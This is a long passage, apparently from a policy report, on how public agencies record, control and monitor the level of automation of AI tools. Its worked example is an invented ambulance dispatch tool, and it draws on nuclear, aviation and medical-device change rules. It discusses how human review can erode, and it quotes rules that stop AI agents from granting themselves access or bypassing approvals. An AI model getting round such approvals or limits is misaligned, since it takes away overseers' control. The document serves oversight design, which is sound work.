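*Automated decision-making when financial statements are filed with the Finnish Trade Register*, from the patent and registration office (PRH), lists both the current deployment decision, from 21 May 2025, and the one it replaced, from October 2024. PRH began automating a new file format on the same day in May, so readers can compare the decisions made before and after that change. The law only requires publication of the decision in force, and Customs supplies its old ones on request. PRH's practice is better for tracing gradual increases in automation, because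 readers can't tell from a single decision whether the level has risen.

An agency's use of automation can grow even under a valid, published decision. Customs automated about 13.4 million of its 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and both the total and the automated share are still rising. As a check, it randomly sends staff some cases that are suitable for automation. An agency that wants to notice growth should write the expected volume into the record.

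The law's main limitation for safety-critical work is that it covers only full automation. PRH explains that a decision drafted by software, then checked and finalised by an officer, is not automated decision-making in the legal sense. Slides for the reform published by Hankeikkuna (2023), the Finnish government's project site, also state that the rules do not restrict assistive automation. An authority therefore needs no deployment decision at the "acts after approval" level, even if its officers have stopped reading the drafts.

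The hypothetical dispatch tool would probably need no deployment decision at any level, because ranking a call is arguably a practical step rather than a decision that ends an administrative case. If the ranking did count as a decision of that kind, the tool could not make it alone, because it was trained on past calls.

### The US inventory

The annual federal inventory covers many more kinds of AI than Finland's law does. For 2025, OMB asked agencies to describe each tool's purpose, outputs, supplier and data, though they could report a short list of common office uses together. For deployed high-impact uses, it added nine fields on safeguards, including testing, independent review, operator training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. None of the fields records what a person must do before the output takes effect.

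A similar field existed a year earlier. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to state whether a rights- or safety-impacting AI could act "without direct human involvement" in a way that could have a significant impact. The test was crude, since a tool that waits for a one-second click would pass as supervised. But a change from "no" to "yes" between two inventories would have shown outsiders that a tool had started to act alone. OMB dropped the field in 2025 and should restore it, preferably with more than two possible answers.

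Agencies left most of the safeguard fields blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers for all 445 high-impact uses in the file that OMB published:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

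Not all of the more than 300 blanks are failures, because the 445 uses include pilots and tools not yet in use, for which OMB required no answers. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 uses, and only 16 of those, or one in eight, had an established process.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. Agencies' public statements can also be more reassuring than their inventory entries. In April 2026, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review.

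OMB also required agencies to publish a summary of every active waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps an AI use secret must still publish how many uses have a waived safeguard and how many safeguards it waived for each. This is a good rule because the public can see the extent of the waivers without learning what the secret tools are.

Agencies have reported few waivers so far, and FedScoop found that most did not mention them. One of the few came from the Department of Energy, which waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact. The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies comply, because an agency that removes the high-impact label no longer needs a waiver.

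### Records that describe the human role

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools in the public sector. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, then for some of the public bodies attached to them. It covers tools that interact directly with the public and tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including software that only makes recommendations. A local ambulance service would normally be outside the mandate but could use the template voluntarily.

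A British record has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part, where the organisation describes how the tool fits into the decision process, what people decide or review, what training they get and how someone can appeal. This tells a reader more about who acts than the US inventory does. But the answers are free text, so "a caseworker makes the final decision" might describe either an hour of careful reading or a single click.

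A fixed scale makes records easier to compare. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has the assessor pick one of four levels of autonomy, explain what it means in practice and justify the choice. The name of a level isn't enough, because two scales can classify the same system differently. The catalogue places automated credit decisions below its top level as long as people can override them afterwards, while on the five working levels the same system "acts alone". An agency should also write down what happens if the person does nothing, because that is harder to misread than the name of a level.

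### Liu and Liu's clinical levels

The newest proposal for such a record is *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 24 November 2026), which sets out five levels for clinical software that can prepare orders, message patients or start a series of steps. Festor, Habli and colleagues had earlier mapped levels of autonomy onto clinical decision-support software.

| Clinical level | What the software may do | Nearest working level |
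|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Informs |
| A1, advisory decision support | Advise on a decision | Recommends |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person authorises it | Acts after approval |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without authorisation for each case | Acts unless stopped, or acts alone |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care autonomously and adapt what it does | Acts alone |

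A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, never to a whole product. The same program could be at A1 for suggesting a drug and A2 for preparing the order.

Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries most. When a system moves from A1 to A2, the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must give each one "explicit, informed" and case-specific authorisation before its release. From A2 to A3, the software no longer needs that authorisation.

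A2 requires "informed" approval, which makes it stricter than "acts after approval". If the dispatchers in the invented example click without reading the transcript, their approval is explicit and specific to each call, but hardly informed. On a strict reading, the tool then no longer meets the conditions for A2, even though every call still has a click in the log. An agency using this definition couldn't rely on the button alone to prove it had stayed at the approved level.

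Liu and Liu propose recording the software's permissions in an "automation scope of practice". In health care, a scope of practice sets out what members of a profession may do, such as which drugs a paramedic may give without calling a doctor. An automation scope of practice lists what the software may do and under which conditions. They also propose controls for withholding an action, lowering the level of automation or suspending the software when those conditions are not met.

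A second document, the "autonomy safety case", ties that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the risks that remain. For the invented service, its main claim might be that the tool, at "acts after approval", ranks calls more safely than the best option without AI. Four narrower claims would have to support it:

1. The tool misranks no more than 2% of the service's own calls.
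2. Dispatchers correct about half of those errors and spoil few correct rankings.
3. Dispatchers can still rank calls acceptably when the tool breaks down.
4. The service would notice if any of this stopped being true.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately. If the dispatchers' catch rate fell to 10%, using the tool would still result in fewer total errors than working without AI. But the second claim would fail, and the service would know it could no longer cite its dispatchers as a safeguard.

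Liu and Liu do not claim to have shown that their scheme makes care safer. They call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level, how much work the documents take and how they affect patient care. Agreement on levels deserves testing first, because a record that two assessors would fill in differently is a poor baseline for detecting creep. They also say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

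### Material that agencies need not keep

An approved level of automation is useful evidence only if the agency also keeps traces of what its staff did. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which went to US agencies on 21 August, explains which traces count as federal records. The answer depends on how people create, keep and use the material, including whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into its own systems. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

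Material kept only for personal convenience may fall outside the law. The National Archives gives the example of an audit trail, a log of someone's queries and results, which some products let the user switch on or off. If an employee keeps one only as a memory aid, and nobody shares it or uses it to make a decision, it is probably a personal file. The same kind of log is likely to be a federal record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

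Letting agencies use some AI without creating records is a reasonable way to avoid archiving millions of trivial questions. In May, more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI through one set of purchasing deals, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). But AI's role often starts to expand informally when people use it for their own convenience.

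Suppose a dispatcher in the invented service pastes notes from a confusing call into a general chat tool, reads the summary, ranks the call and closes the window. If federal rules applied, the dispatcher's reliance on the summary would favour treating it as a record. But only the dispatcher knows how much the summary affected the ranking, and the text may exist only on the supplier's computers. The National Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an outside platform passively retains. If a death later leads to an investigation, the log may no longer exist.

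Agencies can also lawfully destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the next one. If a hospital treated AI drafts of clinical notes this way, it would keep the final notes but could no longer check how often clinicians had corrected the drafts.

National Archives guidance allows agencies to prevent this. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what is a record, and may preserve material to meet its own legal or business needs. Before the tool goes live, the agency should list in the decision which logs it will keep and for how long. The guidance covers only records law, so an agency that follows it fully may still keep too little to measure a catch rate.

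### A sample record

The record below is for the invented ambulance service, and its names and results are also invented. Its plain layout comes from a deployment decision by the insurance company If, *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* (2024). Finland's law also covers private bodies that perform public tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 2027-03, signed 15 February 2027, effective 1 March 2027 |
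| Task | Ranking emergency calls in four urgency categories, about 1,000 a day |
| Outside this decision | Choosing crews; choosing callers for a nurse's phone call instead of an ambulance |
| Approved level | Acts after approval for calls in English on a clear line; informs on all others |
| If the dispatcher does nothing | The call waits, and an alarm sounds after 60 seconds |
| Reasons | Dispatchers alone misrank 4% of calls, or 2.5% with better questions. The trial results imply about 1.5% with the tool and attentive review |
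| Evidence | The tool misranked 2% of calls in a three-month trial. In a simulator, dispatchers corrected 30 of 60 planted errors, including 17 of 20 cardiac arrests ranked too low, and spoiled 0.5% of correct rankings |
| Levels rejected | Recommends: slower, with no fewer errors. Acts unless stopped: a wrong ranking could take effect unseen |
| Conditions | Dispatchers see the full transcript and have 30 seconds for each check. Nobody adds a timer without a new decision |
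| Reviewers' main criticism | Sixty planted errors are too few, and dispatchers knew it was a trial |
| Response | Unannounced repeat in the simulator by 1 June 2027, with 200 errors |
| Remaining risk | About 1,490 misranked calls per 100,000, some of them life-threatening |
| Risk acceptance | Ruth Calder, director of operations |
| Review body | The board, 6 votes to 1, on 10 February 2027 |
| Log for each call | Software version, automation setting, proposed and final categories, seconds with the transcript open; kept for five years |
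| Expiry | 28 February 2028, or earlier after a significant change |
| Public version | Everything here; the list of phrases that raise a call's urgency stays internal |

The five items Finland requires would fill only a few of these rows. They don't include a level, a test result or a statement of the remaining risk, which a coroner or a new director would probably want to see first.

The row on what happens if the dispatcher does nothing is for the staff, who can compare it with the screen on any shift. If calls start moving by themselves, somebody has changed the level of automation. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review of AI at medical research sites, recommends stating the user's role, how the person and the AI interact, and when to override or escalate. An ambulance service could put the instructions for overriding and escalating on a card at each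 desk.

Listing the tasks the decision does not cover matters because a record that covers only "use of the dispatch tool" would let a shift manager apply the scores to something more dangerous. With the list, using the scores to decide who gets no ambulance would clearly need a new decision.

The log makes it possible to compare the approved level of automation with the level used in practice. The service can also use it to answer a question from a patient's family about a particular night. Nobody can tell a caller about the automation while they are describing a cardiac arrest, but the service can tell them or their relatives afterwards.

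### Box-ticking and exposure

Agencies may fill in such a form without thinking, and Traficom's repeated reasons are good evidence of that risk. The same can happen with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those responsible for the safety case had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway.

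An agency can discourage empty answers by requiring entries specific enough to be proved false. OMB's list includes the multiple-choice field "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted?", and an agency can truthfully answer yes after a very poor test. But an auditor can check a claim such as "Dispatchers corrected 30 of 60 planted errors" against the trial data. The reviewers' criticism also belongs in the record in their own words, since the director has an interest in softening it.

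Such entries take work, so an agency shouldn't require all of them for every tool. For the invented service's transcription software, it might be enough to record the task, the level, the person responsible and one test result. Even boilerplate has some value. Traficom's decisions reveal little about quality, but they give the public a start date and a responsible official for each procedure.

Publishing the full decision could expose some weaknesses. An attacker could exploit details of how to crash the software, and callers could exploit the phrases that move a call up the queue. The service should withhold such details and publish the rest, which is how OMB handles sensitive entries in the federal inventory. OMB does not allow withholding to hide inefficiency, errors or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment.

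A catch rate of 50% is embarrassing, but it is of little use to a hostile reader and very useful to a neighbouring service that is about to buy the same tool. The federal inventory also suggests that agencies rarely need to withhold whole entries, at least outside defence and intelligence, which it doesn't cover. AI Analytics counted only 24 withheld entries among 3,611.

Publishing the record could, however, make the people who write it less candid. A reviewer who expects a criticism to appear in the newspaper may soften it, and a director who fears a lawsuit may leave out the remaining risk. Finland adds to this pressure by applying the criminal liability rules for officials to public employees who carry out duties under its automation law. The service could reduce the pressure by publishing the reviewers' own summary and keeping their working notes for the board and auditors. It shouldn't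 keep the whole record private, because dispatchers, paramedics and patients' families are among the people best placed to notice that the level of automation has risen, and they can only notice if they know what the director approved.

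## Changes that require a new decision

In the invented example, Ruth Calder's decision covers the dispatch tool the service tested, used on the kinds of calls in the trial by dispatchers who have 30 seconds for each check. Any of these can change while the decision record stays the same. Under change control, an agency compares each planned change with the assessment behind the approval, and makes a new decision if that assessment no longer fits. Finnish authorities have a similar legal duty for fully automated decisions, but several safety regulators have worked out the steps in more detail.

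### Significant modifications

In M-25-21, OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition explicitly includes significant changes to the context, scope or intended purpose. If the invented service began using its urgency scores to choose who gets a nurse's phone call instead of an ambulance, that would be a significant modification even if the software stayed the same.

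This is a good definition because it doesn't depend on how much code has changed. Adding a 20-second timer takes very little code, but it would make the statement "the call waits" in Calder's record false.

The duties attached to the definition are weaker. An agency's impact assessment must include requirements for reassessing a tool after significant modifications "to an underlying AI system", and an official could read those words as excluding a staff cut. OMB doesn't say who decides whether a change is significant, and it doesn't require the official who accepted the risk to sign again. Agencies must also monitor high-impact tools for changes in the system, its data or its context, but they can find a change this way only after it has happened.

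### The US nuclear rule

Nuclear plants have the most developed system. A US plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might have and the reasons to expect that its defences will work. The regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, whose current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, determines which changes the plant may make without asking the NRC first. The industry's trade association explains how to apply it in NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft that the association sent to the NRC for endorsement. The process runs roughly as follows:

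1. Engineers satisfy themselves that the change is safe.
2. They check whether a more specific regulation covers it, and whether it would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. Altering those always requires a licence amendment.
3. They screen the change. If it has no adverse effect on a function that the safety analysis relies on, on how people or machines perform that function, or on the evidence that it works, the plant can go ahead.
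4. Otherwise, they evaluate the change in writing against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the plant needs a licence amendment before making the change.
5. If it meets none, the plant makes the change, keeps the evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A change meets one of the first four criteria if it causes more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. It meets one of the next two if it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a result nobody has evaluated. The last two cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the calculation methods in the safety analysis.

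The criteria only determine whether the NRC has to check the engineers' earlier judgement that a change is safe. Meeting a criterion therefore doesn't mean that the change is dangerous.

Several of NEI's examples apply almost directly to automation levels. One screening question is whether a change converts an automatic feature to a manual one, or the reverse. In another example, a plant moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so operators make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis assumed that a broken pipe would go unnoticed for at most four hours, so the new rota needs a full evaluation, even though a manager might have seen it as purely a staffing matter.

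The rule also has gaps. Under NEI's guidance, a plant doesn't need an evaluation to let someone other than the shift supervisor authorise radioactive liquid releases, because the safety analysis doesn't depend on who authorises them. For a dispatch tool, though, who approves can matter a great deal. The NRC also gets no summary of the changes a plant screens out, so a screening mistake may go unnoticed.

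Once a plant has made a change, the updated safety report becomes the baseline for judging the next one. If the invented service worked that way and cut its 30-second review window by 10% seven times in a row, each cut might look minimal, but dispatchers would end up with about 14 seconds. The service should therefore compare every change with the conditions in the signed record rather than with recent practice.

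### San Onofre

Plant operators apply the criteria to their own changes and can get the answer wrong. Southern California Edison used 50.59 to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant from 2009 without prior NRC approval, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. KPBS reported that the plant shut down in January 2012 after a minor radiation leak, and that hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators turned out to be damaged. The NRC blamed vibration caused by design changes, and the plant never restarted.

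The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether Edison should have asked for a license amendment. According to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*, it found "no assurance" that NRC inspectors were right in 2009 to accept that the plant didn't need one. A former regional official told the investigators that the generators were "basically unlicensable". But a later NRC review (2015) concluded that the 50.59 process was appropriate for replacing large components.

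The two conclusions are compatible, because a sound rule can still fail when the company that wants the change misapplies it and the inspectors miss the mistake. An agency can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project do the screening.

### Air traffic control in Europe

European air traffic rules involve the regulator earlier. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that plans a change to its "functional system" must notify the competent authority, usually the national aviation regulator. The authority then decides whether to review the provider's safety argument, considering at least how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. If it reviews the argument, the provider can't put the change into service until the authority approves the argument. Even without a review, the provider must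 complete its own safety assessment.

The regulation defines a functional system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including software. Cutting the number of controllers who check a tool's output can therefore be a change to the system, just as a software update can.

| | US nuclear plants, 50.59 | European air traffic, 2017/373 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the regulator reviews a change | The plant, using the eight criteria | The regulator |
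| When the regulator hears of a change it does not review | Up to 24 months later, or not at all if the plant screened it out | Beforehand |
| Whether changes to staffing count | If they affect something the safety analysis relies on | Yes, if they change the functional system |

The European arrangement is better at catching a change that its owner has misjudged. But the regulator has to read every notification, and may not have enough specialists to review the ones that need review.

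### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a tool that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the result only if it still finds at least 95% of tumours. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without a new submission. Significant changes outside the plan generally still need a new submission.

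In July 2026 the NRC proposed a similar shift for the computer models that plants use in their safety analyses. At present a plant usually needs an amendment to replace one calculation method with another, unless the NRC has already approved the new one for that use. Under the proposal, a plant could change methods without an amendment, as long as it followed an NRC-approved programme for checking that a model is correctly built, matches reality and has known margins of error. The NRC would still have to approve the programme for each method, because it doesn't think one generic process would suit them all.

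A second part of the proposal would let plants use risk calculations, such as the expected frequency of reactor core damage, to show that an increase in accident frequency is minimal. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from an August meeting, gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule and included a question about whether the changes to 50.59 would work for plants with digital systems.

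### Models that the vendor updates

All these rules are harder to apply if the tool runs on a general AI model (one trained for many different tasks) that its vendor hosts and updates often. For example, the supplier of the hypothetical dispatch tool might rebuild it on such a model, whose vendor releases a new version every month.

The nuclear rule would fail because it compares a change with malfunctions that somebody has already evaluated, and nobody has a complete list of such malfunctions for a general model. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) warns that even one digital device may not be equivalent to the one it replaces, since it can respond and fail differently. Engineers can still clear a simple digital device at the screening step, partly because they can test it comprehensively and it has a long operating history. A model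 that changes every month never builds up that history. In the invented service, each version would handle only about 30,000 calls before it was replaced.

NEI also singles out common cause failure, in which one software fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. If every dispatcher uses the same model, a new fault in it affects them all at the same time.

The European rule requires a provider to give notice of changes it is planning, but the provider can't do that if the vendor updates the model without warning. Even if the vendor gives warning, the provider may not know enough about what was altered to argue that the change is safe.

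An FDA-style plan is designed for an organization that controls how its model is retrained, and an agency renting a general model doesn't have that control. The plan also has to describe specific modifications, but one update to a general model can change how it handles accents, abbreviations and drug names. An agency could instead approve any version that stays within stated limits on a fixed set of tests. That would be much more practical, but it would protect callers only against failures that the tests cover.

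All three approaches work better if the contract lets the service keep a fixed version. The service could then run each new version on a copy of its live calls, without showing dispatchers the output, and switch once it was satisfied with the results. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the contract should also guarantee several months of overlap between versions. If the vendor refuses, the service should keep the tool at "informs", where a bad update can do less harm.

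### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) more control over the aircraft during development. MCAS was flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it acted only when the main wings met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was also under high g-force, as in a tight turn at high speed. That design let it move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

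In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It removed the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle could activate MCAS. It also raised the limit for a single activation to 2.5 degrees at low speed, roughly four times the original limit. That comparison understates the change because MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

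On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 after another faulty reading, killing 157 people.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not. An international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities had also found, in October 2019, that Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed.

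An update to the hazard assessment in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, should have caught the problem. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and it kept that rating for the more powerful version. Indonesian accident investigators found that, because of this rating, MCAS did not undergo more rigorous failure analysis. The rating depended on pilots responding within a few seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic.

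An internal update might not have been enough, since Boeing could have repeated the assumption about pilots. The FAA's certification engineers also needed to see the revised assessment, because they might have asked what would happen if the sensor failed and several cockpit alarms went off at once. A rule requiring a new submission whenever a function gains authority, or loses a condition that limits it, would have given them the chance to ask.

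Congress added a similar rule in December 2020. Makers of large passenger aircraft must tell the FAA about any design or analysis change that would materially alter the safety-critical information they have submitted. The FAA must also set milestones during certification for checking whether a system has changed enough that it should count as novel.

### Four changes to the dispatch tool

The invented service could screen changes with four questions:

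1. Does the change alter what happens if the dispatcher does nothing?
2. Will the tool take calls, or serve a purpose, that the trial did not cover?
3. Does the change break or relax a condition in the record?
4. Could it affect the tool's errors, or how many of them dispatchers catch?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, Calder has to make a new decision before the change takes effect. If only the last answer is yes, the tool needs a short test against limits set in advance, and Calder has to make a new decision if it fails. "Don't know" counts as yes. Someone outside the control room's management should answer the questions, and the service should keep the answers even when they are all no.

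| Proposed change | What the questions reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The error rate and catch rate may differ | Short test |
| Calls from fall alarms worn by older people | The trial included none | New decision; the tool only informs on these calls until then |
| Review window cut from 30 seconds to 15 | Breaks a condition; dispatchers may miss more errors | New decision |
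| Fewer dispatchers on each shift | Breaks the same condition if they no longer have 30 seconds | New decision, or a narrower use of the tool |

The short test for a new version could use 5,000 old calls. If the version misranked 100 of them, its true error rate would probably be between 1.6% and 2.4%. But only about five of those errors would be cardiac arrests ranked too low, and a version prone to twice as many could easily pass by luck. The service therefore needs a separate set of cardiac arrest calls for testing. It should also rerun the simulator with planted errors of the kinds the new version makes, because dispatchers may have learned to spot only the old kinds.

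The fall alarms show how an approval can cover something nobody assessed. Calder approved the tool for "calls in English on a clear line", and many of the new calls would fit that description. But the caller may be lying across the room from the alarm's microphone, saying very little. The record's wording allows Calder to use the tool on these calls, and Calder would rule them out only if it asked the question about the trial.

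Shortening the review window is like NEI's example of the longer shifts. Suppose a simulator trial showed that cutting the window to 15 seconds lowered the catch rate from 50% to 30%, with everything else unchanged. The service would then misrank 1,890 calls in 100,000 instead of 1,490. Calder might still accept that if callers waited less, but she would have to sign off on the change.

Cutting dispatchers is the easiest change to miss, because the proposal reaches the finance committee as a budget paper. The service should attach the four questions to every staffing proposal for the control room. A heavier workload can also weaken the checks when nobody has proposed a change, and only measurements taken during live operation would show that.

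Managers may also propose two changes together, such as a new version and a shorter window because that version is more accurate. NEI advises plants to evaluate interdependent changes as one, and the service should do the same. Otherwise, a reviewer could test the new version only with 30-second checks, and the service would not know how it performs with 15-second checks.

### Expiry dates

Screening works only when somebody notices a change. Callers' habits, the mix of illnesses and the experience of the staff can all shift slowly without anyone proposing it. An expiry date makes the agency review its decision even if nobody has noticed these shifts, which is why Calder's approval ends after a year.

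M-25-21 sets no maximum length for a pilot, so the official who certifies one should put its end date in writing. The pilot should stop on that date, because nobody has accepted the risk of running the tool for longer. The project team should build the cut-off into the software at the start, since a date that is only written down is easy to ignore.

Stopping an approved tool can do harm. If Calder's approval lapsed because of a postponed board meeting and dispatchers went back to ranking calls alone, they would misrank about 175 more calls a week than with the tool and attentive review. The service should start the renewal about three months before the approval expires. It could also let the board's chair extend the approval once, for 30 days, with a written reason.

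The NRC's proposal for early site permits suggests another approach. These permits settle most questions about a site before a company applies to build a reactor there, and they currently last up to 20 years. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC wants to remove the expiry date because the need to renew isn't tied to any change in the site. Information that goes out of date, such as population and earthquake data, would stay settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated it.

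It is sensible to put the expiry date on the evidence instead of the permission. In the dispatch record, the catch rate might be valid for six months and the tool's error rate for one model version, while the reasons for leaving the choice of crews to dispatchers could stand for years. The holder of a site permit could choose when to update it, but that is reasonable only because an empty site endangers nobody in the meantime. The dispatch tool ranks a thousand callers a day, so its automation level should drop on a fixed date unless somebody renews the evidence.

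### The cost of asking again

The main objection to change control is that it can block safety improvements. The nuclear industry has made this complaint for decades. NEI wrote in 2000 that plants had withdrawn some beneficial changes after learning they would need a licence amendment. The NRC now accepts part of the argument, writing in its 2026 proposal that the current rule can discourage plants from adopting better analytical tools.

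Delaying an update can harm callers in the invented service too. An update that cut the tool's own error rate from 2% to 0.5% would roughly halve the number of misranked calls if dispatchers checked as carefully as before. If a full review delayed that update by six weeks, about 310 more callers would be put in the wrong category. And if every monthly update needed a full review of 30 working days, one person could not keep up.

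If every update instead got a two-day test, and only the versions that failed (say, two) got a full review, a year's updates would take 84 working days. So the objection is a good argument against treating every change alike, but a weak one against screening changes. The San Onofre generators were meant to be better than the ones they replaced, and Boeing extended MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled.

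An improvement to the tool can also make the approved level of automation wrong. A new version might make fewer errors on its own than it does when dispatchers approve every call. The service could install that version after a short test, then decide separately whether to keep requiring dispatchers' approval.

Some changes can't wait even two days. If the vendor finds a security hole, the service should install the fix at once and test it afterwards. A shift supervisor who suspects the tool is failing should also be able to drop it to "informs" immediately, without asking anyone. Changes from automatic to manual can create risks too, which is why NEI's guidance covers them. Dispatchers who have lost practice, for example, may rank calls badly. The supervisor should therefore report the change the same day, and Calder should decide within a week whether to keep it.

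## Keeping practice at the approved level

Screening proposed changes doesn't catch a dispatcher who gradually stops reading transcripts. The invented ambulance service can keep its software at the approved level of automation by limiting the software's permissions, but those limits don't keep dispatchers attentive. The service therefore has to measure how well they check and be ready to lower the tool's level of automation.

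### Permissions as technical limits

A tool can often do more than an agency has approved. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates AI systems on two five-step scales. The capability scale covers what a system can technically do, from C1, giving a result when called, to C5, running an entire operation. The allowed-autonomy scale covers what the company lets it do, from A1, single tasks started by a person, to A5, acting alone within policies that people set beforehand. The capability rating limits how much autonomy the company can allow, but the company may allow less.

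ExxonMobil runs two AI systems one level of automation below their ceilings. The first finds gaps in drilling data and could fix them unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

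By that reasoning, the invented dispatch tool should only recommend, because a wrong ranking can kill someone before anyone notices the mistake. However, a dispatcher usually has less time for a call than an engineer has for a field report, and the service's own trial found that working at the "recommends" level was slower and produced no fewer errors. ExxonMobil's middle level, A3, is also too broad for this decision because it combines two different working levels: actions that a person approves and reversible actions that nobody approves. Zheng and colleagues give no incident figures, so their examples show that a large company can use the distinction, but not that it prevents accidents.

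For the dispatch tool, a setting in the supplier's menu is a weak limit because a supervisor can change it. A stronger limit is to let the tool's account write only a proposed category. The separate dispatch system would then queue a call only after a dispatcher had confirmed it from their own login, even if somebody switched on the tool's 20-second timer. Changing the account's permissions should require two people, one of them from outside the control room.

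The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which publishes AI standards for Australia's federal agencies, added rules of this kind for AI agents in June. Agencies must give each agent its own identity, restrict it to the information and tools it needs, and prevent it from assigning itself more access. They should also design the workflow so that agents can't bypass approvals.

Other governments are still working out their approach. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), which brings together officials from several countries, wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them, as people move from directing each step to setting a goal and boundaries. In *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama (2026) report on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations, including some public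 bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many let agents work only up to set points where a person must review or approve. This offers limited reassurance, because the organisations were describing themselves and could give the same answer while letting a tool act alone within narrow limits.

A technical limit can require someone to click before a call joins the queue, but it can't ensure that they have read the transcript. It also can't stop staff from using the urgency scores for unapproved purposes.

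### Override rates, review times and caseloads

The easiest measurement is the number of calls that joined the queue without an approval click, which should be zero at the "acts after approval" level. The other figures in the log are harder to interpret.

The override rate is the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers change. In the invented trial it was about 1.5%. Suppose it rises to 5.9%. The error formula used to choose the level gives at least two explanations, shown here per 100,000 calls:

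| | The tool got worse | The overrides got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors that dispatchers correct | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Correct rankings that dispatchers spoil | 445 | 4,900 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Wrong categories after review | 5,945 | 5,900 |

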